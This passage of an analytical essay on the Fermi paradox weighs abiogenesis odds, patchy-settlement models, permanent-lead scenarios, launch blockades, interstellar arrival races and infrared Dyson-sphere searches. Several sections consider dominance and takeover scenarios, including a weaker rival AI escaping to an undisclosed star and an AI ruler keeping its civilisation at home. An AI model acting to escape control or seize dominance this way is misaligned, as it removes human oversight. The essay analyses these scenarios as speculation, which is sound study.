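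### Newer evidence on how easily life starts

Life appeared early in Earth's history, which suggests that it starts easily. But if intelligence usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, life had to start early to produce us before Earth becomes uninhabitable, however unlikely an early start was. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allows for this by calculating the lowest odds that the evidence can give in favour of a fast origin:

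odds ≥ T / (2 × t),

where T is the total time for which Earth supports life and t is the time between the first oceans and the first evidence of life. The formula holds if Earth stays habitable for at least another t years. Kipping takes T to be 5.3 billion years. The oldest fossils, at 3.7 billion years, make t about 0.7 billion and the odds nearly 4 to 1. In 2024 Moody and colleagues used genes to date the last common ancestor of everything now alive to 4.2 billion years ago. That cuts t to 0.2 billion and raises the odds to 13 to 1, past the 10 to 1 that statisticians usually call strong evidence.

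Odds of 13 to 1 would shrink the share of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's distribution in which life rarely starts from half to one fourteenth. The chance that we are alone would fall from 52% to about 16% for the galaxy, and from 38% to about 5% for the observable universe. Kipping cautions that the date of the common ancestor comes from recent work that may not hold up, and that planets like Earth may be very rare, in which case life would still be rare, but because of a low ne instead of a low fl.

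*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) argues that the mere existence of life on Earth is evidence that life starts easily, because Earth was an ordinary lifeless planet of its kind before life began. Starting from equal odds of a fast and a slow origin, the paper puts the probability that life typically starts well within a planet's habitable period above 91%. This inference seems hasty, because if life had failed to start here, nobody would have been around to choose Earth as the example. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, try to account for this kind of selection and conclude that life's early start doesn't rule out pessimistic estimates of how common life is.

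### Settlement that leaves gaps

Even if civilisations are fairly common, they might have missed us without any race between them. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, assumed that colonising voyages have a maximum distance, and that colonies soon develop their own cultures because messages from home take years to arrive. In this model, each new colony has a probability P of founding further colonies, and otherwise never does. This makes settlement a problem in percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through porous material.

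Suppose each colony has n neighbours within range. One of them founded it, which leaves n − 1, and on average P × (n − 1) of these become colonisers. If that number is below 1, the spread dies out. Landis thought a realistic n was about five, which would put the threshold for P at one in four. The true threshold is higher because neighbouring colonies can reach many of the same worlds. In his example of a cubic grid, where each site has six neighbours, the threshold is about 0.31. He set P at one in three, close to the threshold, where both the settled regions and the gaps between them can be of any size.

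This partly answers Hart's demand for an explanation without exceptions, since it holds no matter how keen a third of all colonies are to expand. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014) replaced the grid with the real positions of stars near the Sun and still found gaps when voyages were short and P was low.

But the gaps last only if colonies never change. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, ran a simulation with the same P and six neighbours, and the spread stopped once colonies that stayed at home had surrounded all the colonisers. When he let colonies die out, colonisers escaped through the vacant sites. The spread also restarted when he gave each colony a 1% chance of changing its attitude at every step. Given enough time, either change led colonies to fill every site, unless they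 died so quickly that the whole civilisation disappeared first. In a simulation by Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman, discussed in Centauri Dreams (2012), settlers filled the galaxy in under 50 million years, including most of the large gaps. Landis's colonies have to keep to one decision for billions of years, which Hart had found hard to believe of the inhabitants of Vega.

*Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) simulated several civilisations competing for planets. The largest stopped growing, partly because many of its planets had used up their attempts at colonisation. A fixed limit on attempts works much like Landis's permanent refusal, so the same objection applies.

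Stars also move, at about 30 kilometres per second near the Sun, so a colony with no suitable world in range can wait for one to drift closer. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) included this motion in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* and found that settlement crosses the galaxy within about 300 million years even if the ships are very slow. Every suitable world behind the settlement front is then settled in less than the galaxy's present age.

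In their model gaps appear later, because settlements die. Suppose that a settlement lasts for an average time Ts and needs an average time Tl to send out a ship and reach another suitable world. The share of suitable worlds that are settled at any moment levels off at

X = 1 − Tl / Ts,

and the chance that a particular world has gone unsettled for a time t is

e^(−X × t / Tl).

For example, if settlements last a million years and need 800,000 years to reach another world, 20% of suitable worlds are settled. The chance that Earth had no settlers in the past million years would then be 78%, but the chance that it had none in the past 100 million years would be about one in 70 billion. The explanation therefore requires earlier settlers to have left no trace that we have noticed. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues think that is plausible, because a settlement that lasted 10,000 years four billion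 years ago would almost certainly have left nothing in the rocks.

It also requires Tl and Ts to be close. If settlements needed only 100,000 years to reach another world, 90% of suitable worlds would be settled, and the chance of a million quiet years on Earth would be about 0.01%. In some simulations, Tl and Ts did not have to be as close, because clusters of neighbouring systems kept resettling one another while the space around them stayed empty. In one such run, the chance that a system went unsettled for a million years was about 89%.

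Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues acknowledge that real settlements would differ, and that the fastest-expanding ones would probably dominate. Like other models of patchy settlement, theirs explains the absence of Hart's colonists better than the absence of Tipler's probes. It also leaves civilisations in the galaxy that we might hear. Our not having heard any isn't much of a problem so far, because by one 2018 estimate, radio searches have covered as small a share of the possibilities as a small pool's worth of water is of the ocean.

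### What is left for a race to explain

None of this rules out races stopping civilisations. As Garrett suggests, a race could shorten the time a civilisation stays detectable, which is L in the Drake equation. But if we may well be alone even without races, the silence is weaker evidence for them.

Suppose that before looking at the sky we give a 10% chance to the idea that races always keep civilisations from becoming visible. If it is true, we are certain to see nobody. If it is false, suppose that we see nobody only if we are alone in the galaxy, which has probability s. After finding the sky empty, we should give the idea a chance of

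0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × s).

Multiplying best guesses gives a tiny s, the chance that we would see nobody without a race, and makes a race practically certain. With Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's 52% for s, the chance of a race rises only from 10% to 18%. If Kipping's odds bring s down to 16%, the chance of a race rises to 41%. Patchy settlement would lower the chance of a race in each case, because it is another reason we might see nobody without one.

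The same calculation supports any other explanation that guarantees an empty sky, so it doesn't favor a race over those explanations. The strength of that support depends mostly on chemistry and biology. If researchers found that life starts easily and often produces intelligence, as it might if Mills and colleagues are right about the hard steps, the silence would again need a special explanation.

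## Whether a lead can be made permanent

If the silence did need a special explanation, a race could provide one only if its winner stayed ahead for billions of years. The winner might do so by holding most of the available resources, or by keeping every rival from getting any. Holding most of them is much easier, but a ruler that wants its civilisation to stay at home has to keep all rivals from getting any.

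### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The obvious way to use such an advantage is by force. Tom Davidson's tentative piece *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a peaceful way to gain one.

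In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, the ratio between them never changes. But if machines could do both mental and physical work, an economy could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Davidson thinks growth might then speed up as the economy gets bigger, although he notes that most economists don't expect AI to have much effect on growth. He models this with

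Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is the same constant for everyone. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The table applies the formula to a leader and to a rest of the world that grows as a single economy.

| Growth in the leader's output | Leader's share if it starts at 51% | Leader's share if it starts at 60% |
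|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 58% | 86% |
| 100 times | 84% | 98% |
| 1,000 times | 98% | 99.8% |

The formula eventually gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so it can describe only the period before growth runs into physical limits. It treats the rest of the world as one economy because other countries could trade among themselves. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters would outgrow it if they did. To win this way, a country or trading bloc has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson finds that plausible for whoever leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

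No country can make everything it needs, and advanced computer chips in particular depend on suppliers all over the world. Davidson imagines that an abrupt end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader's share would stay the same, though, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months.

Davidson is much less sure how copying would affect a lead. A leader has to invent each technology, while its rivals can buy, steal or take apart the result. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades this way. Preventing copying would take a large, coordinated effort, and the leader's own companies would resist it because they would want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside any one country. He expects American AI to end up instructing workers in, say, Germany on how to build robots in German factories, and those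 robots would then build more robots there.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so if the leader progressed a hundred times faster than normal, ideas would not leak a hundred times faster to compensate. This is a good answer about spies, but it doesn't address the German factory, where the leader's own companies hand over the technology in the course of business. The reply applies best to a leader that sells nothing, such as a small group that has seized power and cares more about its share of the world than about getting rich.

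A bloc that outgrows everyone else may not hold together. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who expected this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

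The lead would also shrink by itself. Technology presumably has limits, and once the leader reaches them, everyone else can catch up. Davidson thinks resources in space could keep the lead from shrinking. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took the same share of the solar system while it was ahead, and kept it, it would still have that 90% after its rivals had learned everything it knew.

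### A race to build a Dyson swarm

A head start in space could also increase the leader's share. Suppose that two groups build solar collectors around the Sun in the same way, using the power from each collector to make more. If their collector area doubles every τ years and one group starts d years earlier, it will be ahead by a factor of

2^(d/τ).

The next table shows the effect of a one-year head start, assuming that growth continues until the swarm is complete and nobody takes anything from anyone else.

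| Time for collectors to double | Leader's advantage | Follower's final share of the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 47% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 33% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 0.02% |

Whether the race has one winner depends mostly on how quickly machines can copy themselves. One writer on space governance estimates that a group that started this feedback loop would have about 80 times its original collector area after four years and 150 times after five. A rival starting then would have to invest that many times as much as the leader originally did to catch up. If the leader had spent $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion after four years or $75 billion after five, and it might not be able to build and launch that much hardware at any price.

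The same writer estimates, as a personal judgement, that a complete swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build. Even a thousandth of the Sun's output is about 20 billion times the power humanity uses now. With that much power, the swarm's owner could threaten rivals with lasers or fast projectiles. It could also shade their collectors by building its own closer to the Sun.

A rival might try to avoid this contest by heading straight for Alpha Centauri and building a swarm there. But the best way to push a ship that far without a swarm would be a large bank of lasers near Earth, and some designs also need lasers to slow the ship down. A group that dominated the solar system could block the beam, preventing the ship from reaching full speed or from stopping at its destination. A ship using its own rockets would avoid this problem but would probably take close to a century or more.

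One reader objected that machines able to multiply in space could also multiply on Earth, and that nobody with such machines would let a rival grow for a whole year without starting too. That is probably right, but if collectors double every month, even a three-month lead gives the leader eight times as many. Another reader thought that growth on Earth might produce a decisive winner before anyone needed to go to space.

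The leader might conceal its work for a while. Thin collectors turned edge-on to Earth would be hard to see, and a new swarm could pass for the power supply of an asteroid mine. The writer gives this deception only about a 20% chance of working. A sceptical reader puts the chance lower, arguing that today's small, separate space projects are very far from a self-copying factory. Closing that gap, in the reader's view, would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, which nobody could hide. The reader also doubts that one group could control the Sun permanently, because radiation would keep wearing down its machines and sending power across the solar system would be difficult.

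### Keeping rivals on the ground

A leader could protect its position by stopping anyone else from leaving Earth. In an abstract in Forethought's *Our research*, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse distinguish soft lock-out from hard lock-out. In soft lock-out, the first mover occupies scarce places such as useful orbits and the best sites on the Moon. In hard lock-out, it uses force, for example with interceptors in space that destroy rockets at launch. *Freedom in outer space at risk*, published by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, warns that a few states with such interceptors could control access to space.

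Moorhouse examined a cruder method in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note on whether somebody could add enough debris to Earth's orbit to make launches impossible. In a summary of the note, *Could space debris block access to outer space*, he explains that the attacker would have to work in secret and could release only what it managed to launch before others stopped it. Rockets could also carry better shielding, which would add a large but manageable amount of weight. Replying to comments on the summary's LessWrong version, he wrote that deliberate debris had seemed potentially very important for humanity's long-term future, but that he now thinks it matters much less. He still suspects that there are better ways to block launches.

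In one of his replies, he considers a rocket that would hit seven pieces of debris on average. If any hit destroys the rocket and the hits are independent, its chance of getting through is e^(−7), or about one in 1,100. Those odds would end ordinary spaceflight. But a group that only needed to get one self-replicating probe out could launch 1,000 cheap rockets and have a 60% chance that at least one survived, even without shielding. A blockade can therefore ruin a rival's space industry without stopping the rival from sending out a probe.

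Interceptors would do better than debris because they can aim, but they would have to cover every launch site. *Can Space Be Disrupted Like the Strait of Hormuz?*, from the American think tank CSIS, makes a related point. Iran effectively closed the strait with a fairly small amount of force, without controlling the sea or the air, and a country could do something similar in space. But only a few countries border the strait, while every country borders space. A blockade would have to work only until the leader no longer cared who followed, which might happen within decades if the leader were rushing to claim the solar system. A ruler that wanted to keep everybody at home would have to maintain the blockade forever.

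### Why the richer group wins

Once ships can leave for other stars, speed matters as well as departure date. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considers two groups of the same species that leave the same place at the same time and try to claim as much of the universe as possible. He assumes that both have reached the limits of technology and can turn matter into energy without loss.

Suppose that a group puts a fraction f of its matter into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch them. Accelerating a mass m to a speed v takes an energy of (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). If the group spends everything it has, then (γ − 1) × f must equal 1 − f. That makes γ equal to 1/f, and the speed is

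v = c√(1 − f²).

A group that puts half its matter into probes can launch them at 87% of the speed of light, or at 99.5% if it puts in only a tenth. These figures don't account for the mass needed to stop. With a perfect engine, a probe must begin braking with a total mass 3.7 times that of its payload to stop from 87% of light speed, and 19.9 times to stop from 99.5%.

The richer group can send identical probes to all the same places and use what is left over to make them faster. It doesn't need to be much richer. If the poorer group puts half of its matter into probes, a rival with 1% more matter would arrive about four years earlier at a star 1,000 light-years away. Sandberg concludes that the richer group wins everywhere if both groups can see what the other is doing.

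A poorer group can still reach some stars first if its rival doesn't know which ones it will target. Suppose that both groups want the same 100 stars, and the richer one has enough matter to send a probe to each with γ = 4, or 97% of light speed. The poorer group has half as much, so if it also sent 100 probes, they would leave with γ = 2 and all arrive second. But if it sends only 40, they can leave with γ = 5, or 98% of light speed, and reach 40 of the stars first. If the richer group knew which 40, it could prevent this by giving its own probes to those stars slightly more energy and accepting a later arrival at the other 60, but otherwise it has to guess. By the same arithmetic, a group with a hundredth of its rival's resources could still be first to just under one star in a hundred, if the rival spread its effort evenly.

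Physical limits on speed make wealth less useful. At 87% of light speed, the thin gas between the stars hits each square metre of a probe with about 46 kilowatts, more than thirty times the intensity of sunlight near Earth. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach 1,800 kelvin, roughly the melting point of iron, at about 99.7% of light speed, although a long, thin probe could go faster. Dust grains may impose a lower speed limit. When both groups travel at the limit, who arrives first depends on whose probes happen to survive the trip. The richer group can send more probes, but it can no longer be sure of reaching each star first.

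### When to leave

The first group to launch may not be the first to arrive. A ship that leaves d years later at a higher speed v₂ will overtake one travelling at v₁ over a distance L if

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d,

with L in light-years and the speeds as shares of the speed of light. Over 1,000 light-years, an improvement from 50% to 51% of light speed is worth a wait of up to 39 years. Over a billion light-years, at close to light speed, Sandberg finds that an improvement of one part in a billion is worth waiting a year.

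Nothing travels faster than light, so setting v₂ to 1 in the same formula gives the head start beyond which no follower can overtake a ship.

| Speed of the first ship | To a star 10 light-years away | 1,000 light-years away | 100,000 light-years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 10 years | 1,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 80% of light speed | 2.5 years | 250 years | 25,000 years |
| 99% of light speed | 5 weeks | 10 years | 1,000 years |

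A one-year lead on Earth could settle who gets the nearest stars, if the leader's ships were fast enough, but not who gets the far side of the galaxy. Sandberg suggests that rational groups might all wait until their technology stops improving, and the richest would then win. A weaker group can foresee this, so it has a reason to leave early and in secret.

A weaker group could also collect more resources before heading for the distant stars. In Sandberg's example, the stronger group controls 80% of a solar system and launches for a destination 200 light-years away at 83% of light speed, which takes 240 years. The weaker group can reach only 55% of light speed, so the same trip would take it 361 years. But if it first spreads to nearby stars, gathers resources there, and then uses everything it has for the long trip, it arrives after 214 years. To arrive first, it has to gather for at least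 7 years to be fast enough, and for no more than 40 to leave in time.

The example assumes that the weaker group can use a star's resources as soon as it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that this would take about 40 years, which is longer than the 26 years the group gains here. The delay matters much less at longer distances. A ship at 83% of light speed takes 41 years longer than light to cross 200 light-years, but 410 years longer to cross 2,000. The plan also works only because the stronger group ignored the nearby stars, which Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake, since the richer group would be ahead again if both gathered resources first.

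Between galaxies, the expansion of space could make a lead permanent, because a group can settle places that its rivals will never be able to reach. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a group whose probes travel at 50% of light speed would be shut out of about 97% of the territory open to a rival at 99%, without any fighting. The slower group could reduce this disadvantage if its probes stopped along the way and accelerated again, since the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting probe. Sandberg reports that one stop every billion years would take the slower probe 86% further, letting it reach about six times the volume. Inside the Milky Way, a leader has no such protection, because every star stays within reach of every rival.

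### How much a race would waste

If each group spends whatever it takes to be faster, the race might use up most of the resources they are competing for. In *Burning the cosmic commons*, Hanson argued that colonists would face pressure to spend more and more of what they found on further expansion. In his scenario, colonists make short trips, so settlement takes many generations, and at every stage those who spend the most on the next voyage advance faster than the others.

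Sandberg argues that a race doesn't have to waste much. His probes travel long distances in few generations, which leaves little time for that kind of selection. Extra speed also brings little benefit once dust and radiation become the limit, and the matter needed to reach that limit is small compared with what the probes go on to claim. As an example, he takes an absurdly high γ of 100 million, which would require about 100 million times as much launch energy as γ = 2. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a group could gather that energy from a region only 464 times as wide. He makes an exception for rivals already at the speed limit, who could burn any amount of resources by adding probes in the hope that one gets lucky.

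The disagreement is mostly about how far each generation travels. One forum writer proposed probes that collect matter and copy themselves in flight. This would bring back Hanson's pressure, because the fastest probes would reach fresh matter first and push much of it backwards as they accelerated. A reader objected that the gain in speed would be tiny. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much energy and saves nine years in every thousand. Over a billion light-years, however, that saves nine million years, so a competitor might well use the extra energy.

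Hanson's colonists also make it harder for a founder to keep its lead. If the colonists who change fastest keep winning the frontier, the founder's descendants will fill the galaxy but may share none of its aims and obey none of its rules. Machines that copy themselves faithfully and travel in long jumps would preserve much more of both. Sandberg still worries that distant groups, with nobody to enforce an agreement between them, might use up resources early instead of waiting for the universe to cool. That would matter much less if Bennett and colleagues are right that there is no need to wait.

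### Escape to an undisclosed star

A 2026 analysis on LessWrong considers two rival AIs, one well ahead of the other. The weaker one sends a fleet to a nearby star. If the leader learns which star, it can send a faster fleet and arrive first. If it doesn't, the weaker AI can take over the star system, use its resources to launch again, and have an advantage in reaching the stars on that side of the Sun. The two might then split the galaxy in proportions that are hard to predict. The analysis concludes that the leader can prevent this only if it starts with overwhelmingly more resources or can intercept the fleet.

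But the leader doesn't need to know the destination if it plans to settle every star anyway. By Sandberg's method, one solar system's worth of matter could send about two million billion tonnes of probes to each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars at 96% of light speed. If the weaker side secretly left for a star 100 light-years away at a tenth of light speed, it would take 1,000 years to arrive. The leader's probes would take about 104 years, so they would get there first even if they left 890 years later. Secrecy therefore protects the weaker side only if it can travel nearly as fast as the leader's probes or goes somewhere the leader has chosen not to go.

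A leader that bans expansion can't protect itself in this way unless it posts guards at other stars, which would mean expanding.

Guarding a system might take little work at first. The same LessWrong analysis estimates that around 100 telescopes could watch a system's asteroid belt for arriving probes, with one more for each planet and its moons, and that a single nuclear explosion would probably destroy a probe once a telescope had found it. Watching the icy bodies further out would take many more telescopes. These estimates assume that the probe is as easy to see as Daedalus, a 1970s British design for a 54,000-ton fusion-powered starship, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter probe weighs five kilograms.

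### Attack and defence between stars

If a fugitive does settle somewhere, the leader has to decide whether to attack it. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably take resources from someone who already holds them. A group that can turn matter into energy can threaten to destroy everything it has rather than surrender it, and an attacker would then have used up its own resources and gained nothing. He adds that this doesn't deter an attacker who wants something other than resources. A leader determined to have no rivals is such an attacker, and would consider the destruction of the fugitive's system a success.

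The writer on space governance also expects defenders to have the advantage. As in the dark forest, an attacker has to act on old information, and an attacker 100 light-years away doesn't learn whether the attack worked until a century after it lands. Clouds of debris around the system can absorb the first shots and give warning of the rest. The defender can use its star's energy and rebuild, while the attacker has to send everything across interstellar space. To capture the system as well as wreck it, the attacker must also defeat any ships that were elsewhere when the attack arrived. The writer guesses that a defender needs only a fifth, or perhaps a twentieth, of the resources an attacker uses.

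Those odds are for two mature systems, each with a Dyson swarm. For the first 20 years or so after arriving, settlers have no swarm and few defences, and the writer expects attackers to have the advantage then. People are also easier to kill than machines, because radiation spread over a large area could give everyone cancer without damaging the collectors. A defender that stops keeping watch can lose everything to a laser beam that arrives without warning.

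Some forum writers suggest that no defence could stop certain weapons, such as vacuum decay. Others answer that a defensive advantage only means that whoever arrives first can easily hold resources that others want, and nobody gains resources from vacuum decay. This distinction makes sense if the rivals all want stars, but it is less reassuring if even one of them would prefer that nobody had any.

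If defence has the advantage, the division of the galaxy is settled early, because the leader can keep what it has taken and so can everyone else who reached a star and had a few decades to prepare. If attack has the advantage, the leader can remove latecomers, but it can't count on keeping its own systems, because any surviving rival may attack them.

The guess of five to one also assumes that the two sides are about the same size. A leader with 1,000 systems could meet even the 20-to-1 ratio against a fugitive with one system by using a fiftieth of its resources. But the attack would take coordination between systems many light-years apart, and it would have to happen before the fugitive spread. Once the fugitive had 200 systems, the leader would need all 1,000 of its systems just to meet the five-to-one ratio.

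A winner could therefore end up with 99.9% of the Milky Way and be in no danger of losing it, while its rivals kept the other 250 million stars. That would be a permanent victory in Davidson's sense, but the winner could not keep the galaxy quiet because it would not control what its rivals did with their stars.

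## Whether winners would go unseen and the rule could hold everywhere

How a winner's rivals use their stars matters to the Fermi paradox only if we could see it. Astronomers have searched nearby stars and other galaxies for the heat that large users of energy should give off, but have found none that they can attribute to a civilisation.

### Why using energy gives off heat

Energy doesn't disappear when a machine uses it. A computer turns nearly all of its electricity into warmth, and a civilisation that isn't storing energy has to get rid of it as fast as it collects it. Wright, Griffith and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, write this balance as

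α + ε = γ + ν,

where α is the starlight a civilisation collects, ε is its energy from other sources, γ is its waste heat, and ν is whatever leaves in another form, such as radio beams or neutrinos. All four are fractions of the starlight available.

A civilisation could beam much of its energy away, but some of it has to leave as heat. If it runs on light from a star at 5,800 kelvin and its machines give off heat at 290 kelvin, about room temperature, the heat is at least 290/5,800, or 5%, of the energy.

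Colder machines would waste less energy and be harder to see, but the area needed to radiate a given amount of heat grows as 1/T⁴, where T is the temperature of the radiating surface. Cooling the outer surface from 290 to 29 kelvin would raise the maximum efficiency only from 95% to 99.5% but would require 10,000 times the area. Wright and colleagues therefore expect waste heat at 150 to 600 kelvin, which is brightest at infrared wavelengths of roughly 5 to 20 micrometres.

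A Dyson swarm would make its star slightly dimmer in visible light and much brighter in the infrared. For a swarm that collects 15% of the light of a 4,000-kelvin star and releases the energy as heat at 255 kelvin, Wright and colleagues estimate that the infrared light increases by a factor of almost 600, but their approximation is accurate only at very long wavelengths. The full formula for heat radiation gives a factor of about 30 at 12 micrometres and 135 at 22, the two wavelengths that matter most in the searches below.

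Dust is the main difficulty in identifying Dyson spheres, because it also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) suggests telling the two apart by their spectra, since a Dyson sphere's spectrum should be smooth, without the features produced by silicate dust. It estimates that the James Webb Space Telescope could detect complete spheres around white dwarfs and red dwarfs up to about 330 light-years away.

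### A hundred thousand galaxies

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in the first paper of the Ĝ series, extend Hart's argument to other galaxies. By this argument, each galaxy should be either empty of starfaring civilisations or full of them. Even with ships no faster than today's probes, filling a galaxy takes about 1% of its age, so only about one inhabited galaxy in a hundred should be partly filled at any given time.

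For the third paper, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) searched images from WISE, a NASA telescope that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. About 100,000 galaxies appear as more than points in those images. The only earlier published search of this kind had covered 163 galaxies.

Griffith and colleagues treated each galaxy as an old elliptical one, which has little dust, and counted all the extra infrared light as waste heat. This overestimates the energy a civilisation could be using, so it gives a safe upper limit. No galaxy had estimated waste heat above 85% of its starlight. Fifty were above 50%, and the team presumes that these are natural galaxies forming stars at an extraordinary rate.

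The method is much less sensitive to civilisations that use a smaller share of their galaxy's starlight. Wright and colleagues show that an ordinary dusty spiral can look as if civilisations were using 20% of its starlight, so one using 10% could go unnoticed. In an elliptical galaxy without dust, a few per cent would stand out.

If a share s of galaxies contained a civilisation using more than 85% of the starlight, the chance of finding none in a survey of 100,000 galaxies would be e^(−100,000 × s). That chance falls to 5% when s is three in 100,000, so such galaxies are probably rarer than that. This limit is too loose to test the model of Hanson and colleagues, in which an expander starts in about one galaxy in a million. The calculation also assumes that galaxies are independent of each other. If expanders cross between galaxies, they would fill whole neighbourhoods, and the survey would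 contain far fewer than 100,000 independent trials.

### Seven candidates near the Sun

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about five million stars within 1,000 light-years for partly built Dyson swarms. About 320,000 of those stars had clean WISE detections at both 12 and 22 micrometres. The team compared these stars with 220,745 models of stars whose swarms capture roughly a tenth or more of the star's light and glow at 100 to 700 kelvin.

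About 11,000 stars fitted one of the models. A neural network then removed stars inside glowing clouds, and further checks removed weak signals, overlapping objects and stars that were probably young. Seven candidates remained, all red dwarfs.

Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, studied these seven and three similar stars. Young stars often have discs of warm dust, but the stars whose spectra the team took showed no sign of youth. Apart from their extra infrared light, all ten looked like normal red dwarfs, and these data alone did not explain that light.

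The infrared light could also come from a galaxy behind the star. WISE cannot separate sources closer together than about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres, or 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked whether the infrared light was centred on each star and looked for faint neighbours in deeper images. In the newest *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) observed two of the stars with the Webb telescope. The table gives the results as of July 2026, with the three additional stars labelled H to J.

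| Candidate | Evidence for a galaxy behind the star |
|---|---|
| A | Suggestive: a radio source nearby |
| B | Strong: a radio source and off-centre infrared light |
| C | Strong: a faint neighbour in near-infrared images |
| D | Confirmed by the Webb telescope |
| E | Confirmed by the Webb telescope |
| F, H, J | Marginal |
| G | Confirmed by radio telescopes in 2025 |
| I | None obvious |

The Webb images show galaxies about one arcsecond from stars D and E. At 15 micrometres, star D supplies only about 2% of the light that WISE had attributed to it. A Dyson sphere would be so close to its star that even Webb would see the two as a single point. Ren and colleagues had found no obvious sign of a galaxy behind star D, so the lack of such a sign behind star I is only weak evidence that no galaxy is there.

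Suazo and colleagues had expected such overlaps to explain only a few of their candidates. They estimated that about 1.2 in 100,000 stars have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths, which gives two or three overlaps. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was behind them. Applying the same rate to all five million stars gives about 60 overlaps.

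Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is also unrealistic, because the other checks would have caught many of the overlaps. They conclude that faint galaxies full of hot dust could explain all seven original candidates. That seems likely, but nobody has yet counted enough such galaxies at this brightness to be sure.

An earlier study by the same project, covering more than 100 million stars, still gives the broadest limit. In the most favourable case, at most about one star in 100,000 has a partial Dyson swarm. If that limit held throughout the Milky Way, the galaxy could still contain up to 2.5 million such swarms.

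### Which races the searches test

The searches are evidence against races whose winners spread across a galaxy and use most of its starlight. Pre-emption often ends this way, and so does a contest within a civilisation if the winner decides to expand. The searches are only weak evidence against winners that build a Dyson swarm around their own star and stop, since a galaxy survey could not detect the change in one star among billions.

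The surveys provide almost no evidence about winners that use little energy. Wright and colleagues calculate that humanity's waste heat is about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. We would have to use roughly two trillion times as much energy as we do now to reach a tenth of the Sun's output. An AI that kept its civilisation at home, as in the domination argument, could run a world far richer than ours without appearing in any of these surveys. The guards of a sleeping civilisation could also go unseen, and a race for dominance that left no survivors would leave nothing to detect.

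But the empty surveys aren't evidence for quiet winners either. Wright and colleagues think that if searches for signals and for waste heat both find nothing, the simplest conclusion is that nobody is there. The alternatives require every civilisation to use too little energy for us to notice, release its heat at very low temperatures, or find a way to hide it. A single exception near us could be visible.

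### How few exceptions the rule allows

Kurzweil and Hart both found it implausible that many civilisations would all meet the same fate, an assumption Wright and colleagues call the monocultural fallacy.

A calculation shows how strong the objection is. Suppose that N civilisations arise, and that each has an independent chance q of escaping whatever stops the others. The chance that none escapes is

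(1 − q)^N ≈ e^(−N × q).

If there were 10,000 civilisations, which is Hart's figure, and a race stopped 999 in every 1,000, q would be 0.001 and the chance that all 10,000 failed would be e^(−10), or about 0.00005. For silence to be as likely as not, q would have to be about 0.00007, meaning that only one civilisation in 14,000 gets through the race. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of civilisations. The last row uses the number that would have arisen in the Milky Way at the rate Garrett assumed.

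| Civilisations so far | Chance that none escapes if q = 0.001 | q at which silence is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.007% |
| 100 million | practically zero | 0.0000007% |

The calculation gives each civilisation one chance to escape, which fits a race that destroys everyone. But a ruler that forbids expansion has to prevent escape every year. If 10,000 civilisations each live under such a ban for a million years, that makes ten billion civilisation-years in which an escape could happen. For an even chance that none escapes, the average time between escapes from a civilisation would have to be about 14 billion years, roughly the age of the universe.

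So a race that ends in ruin needs less consistency than one that ends in a lasting ban, but the ruin has to come before the civilisation spreads to other stars.

### When outcomes are linked

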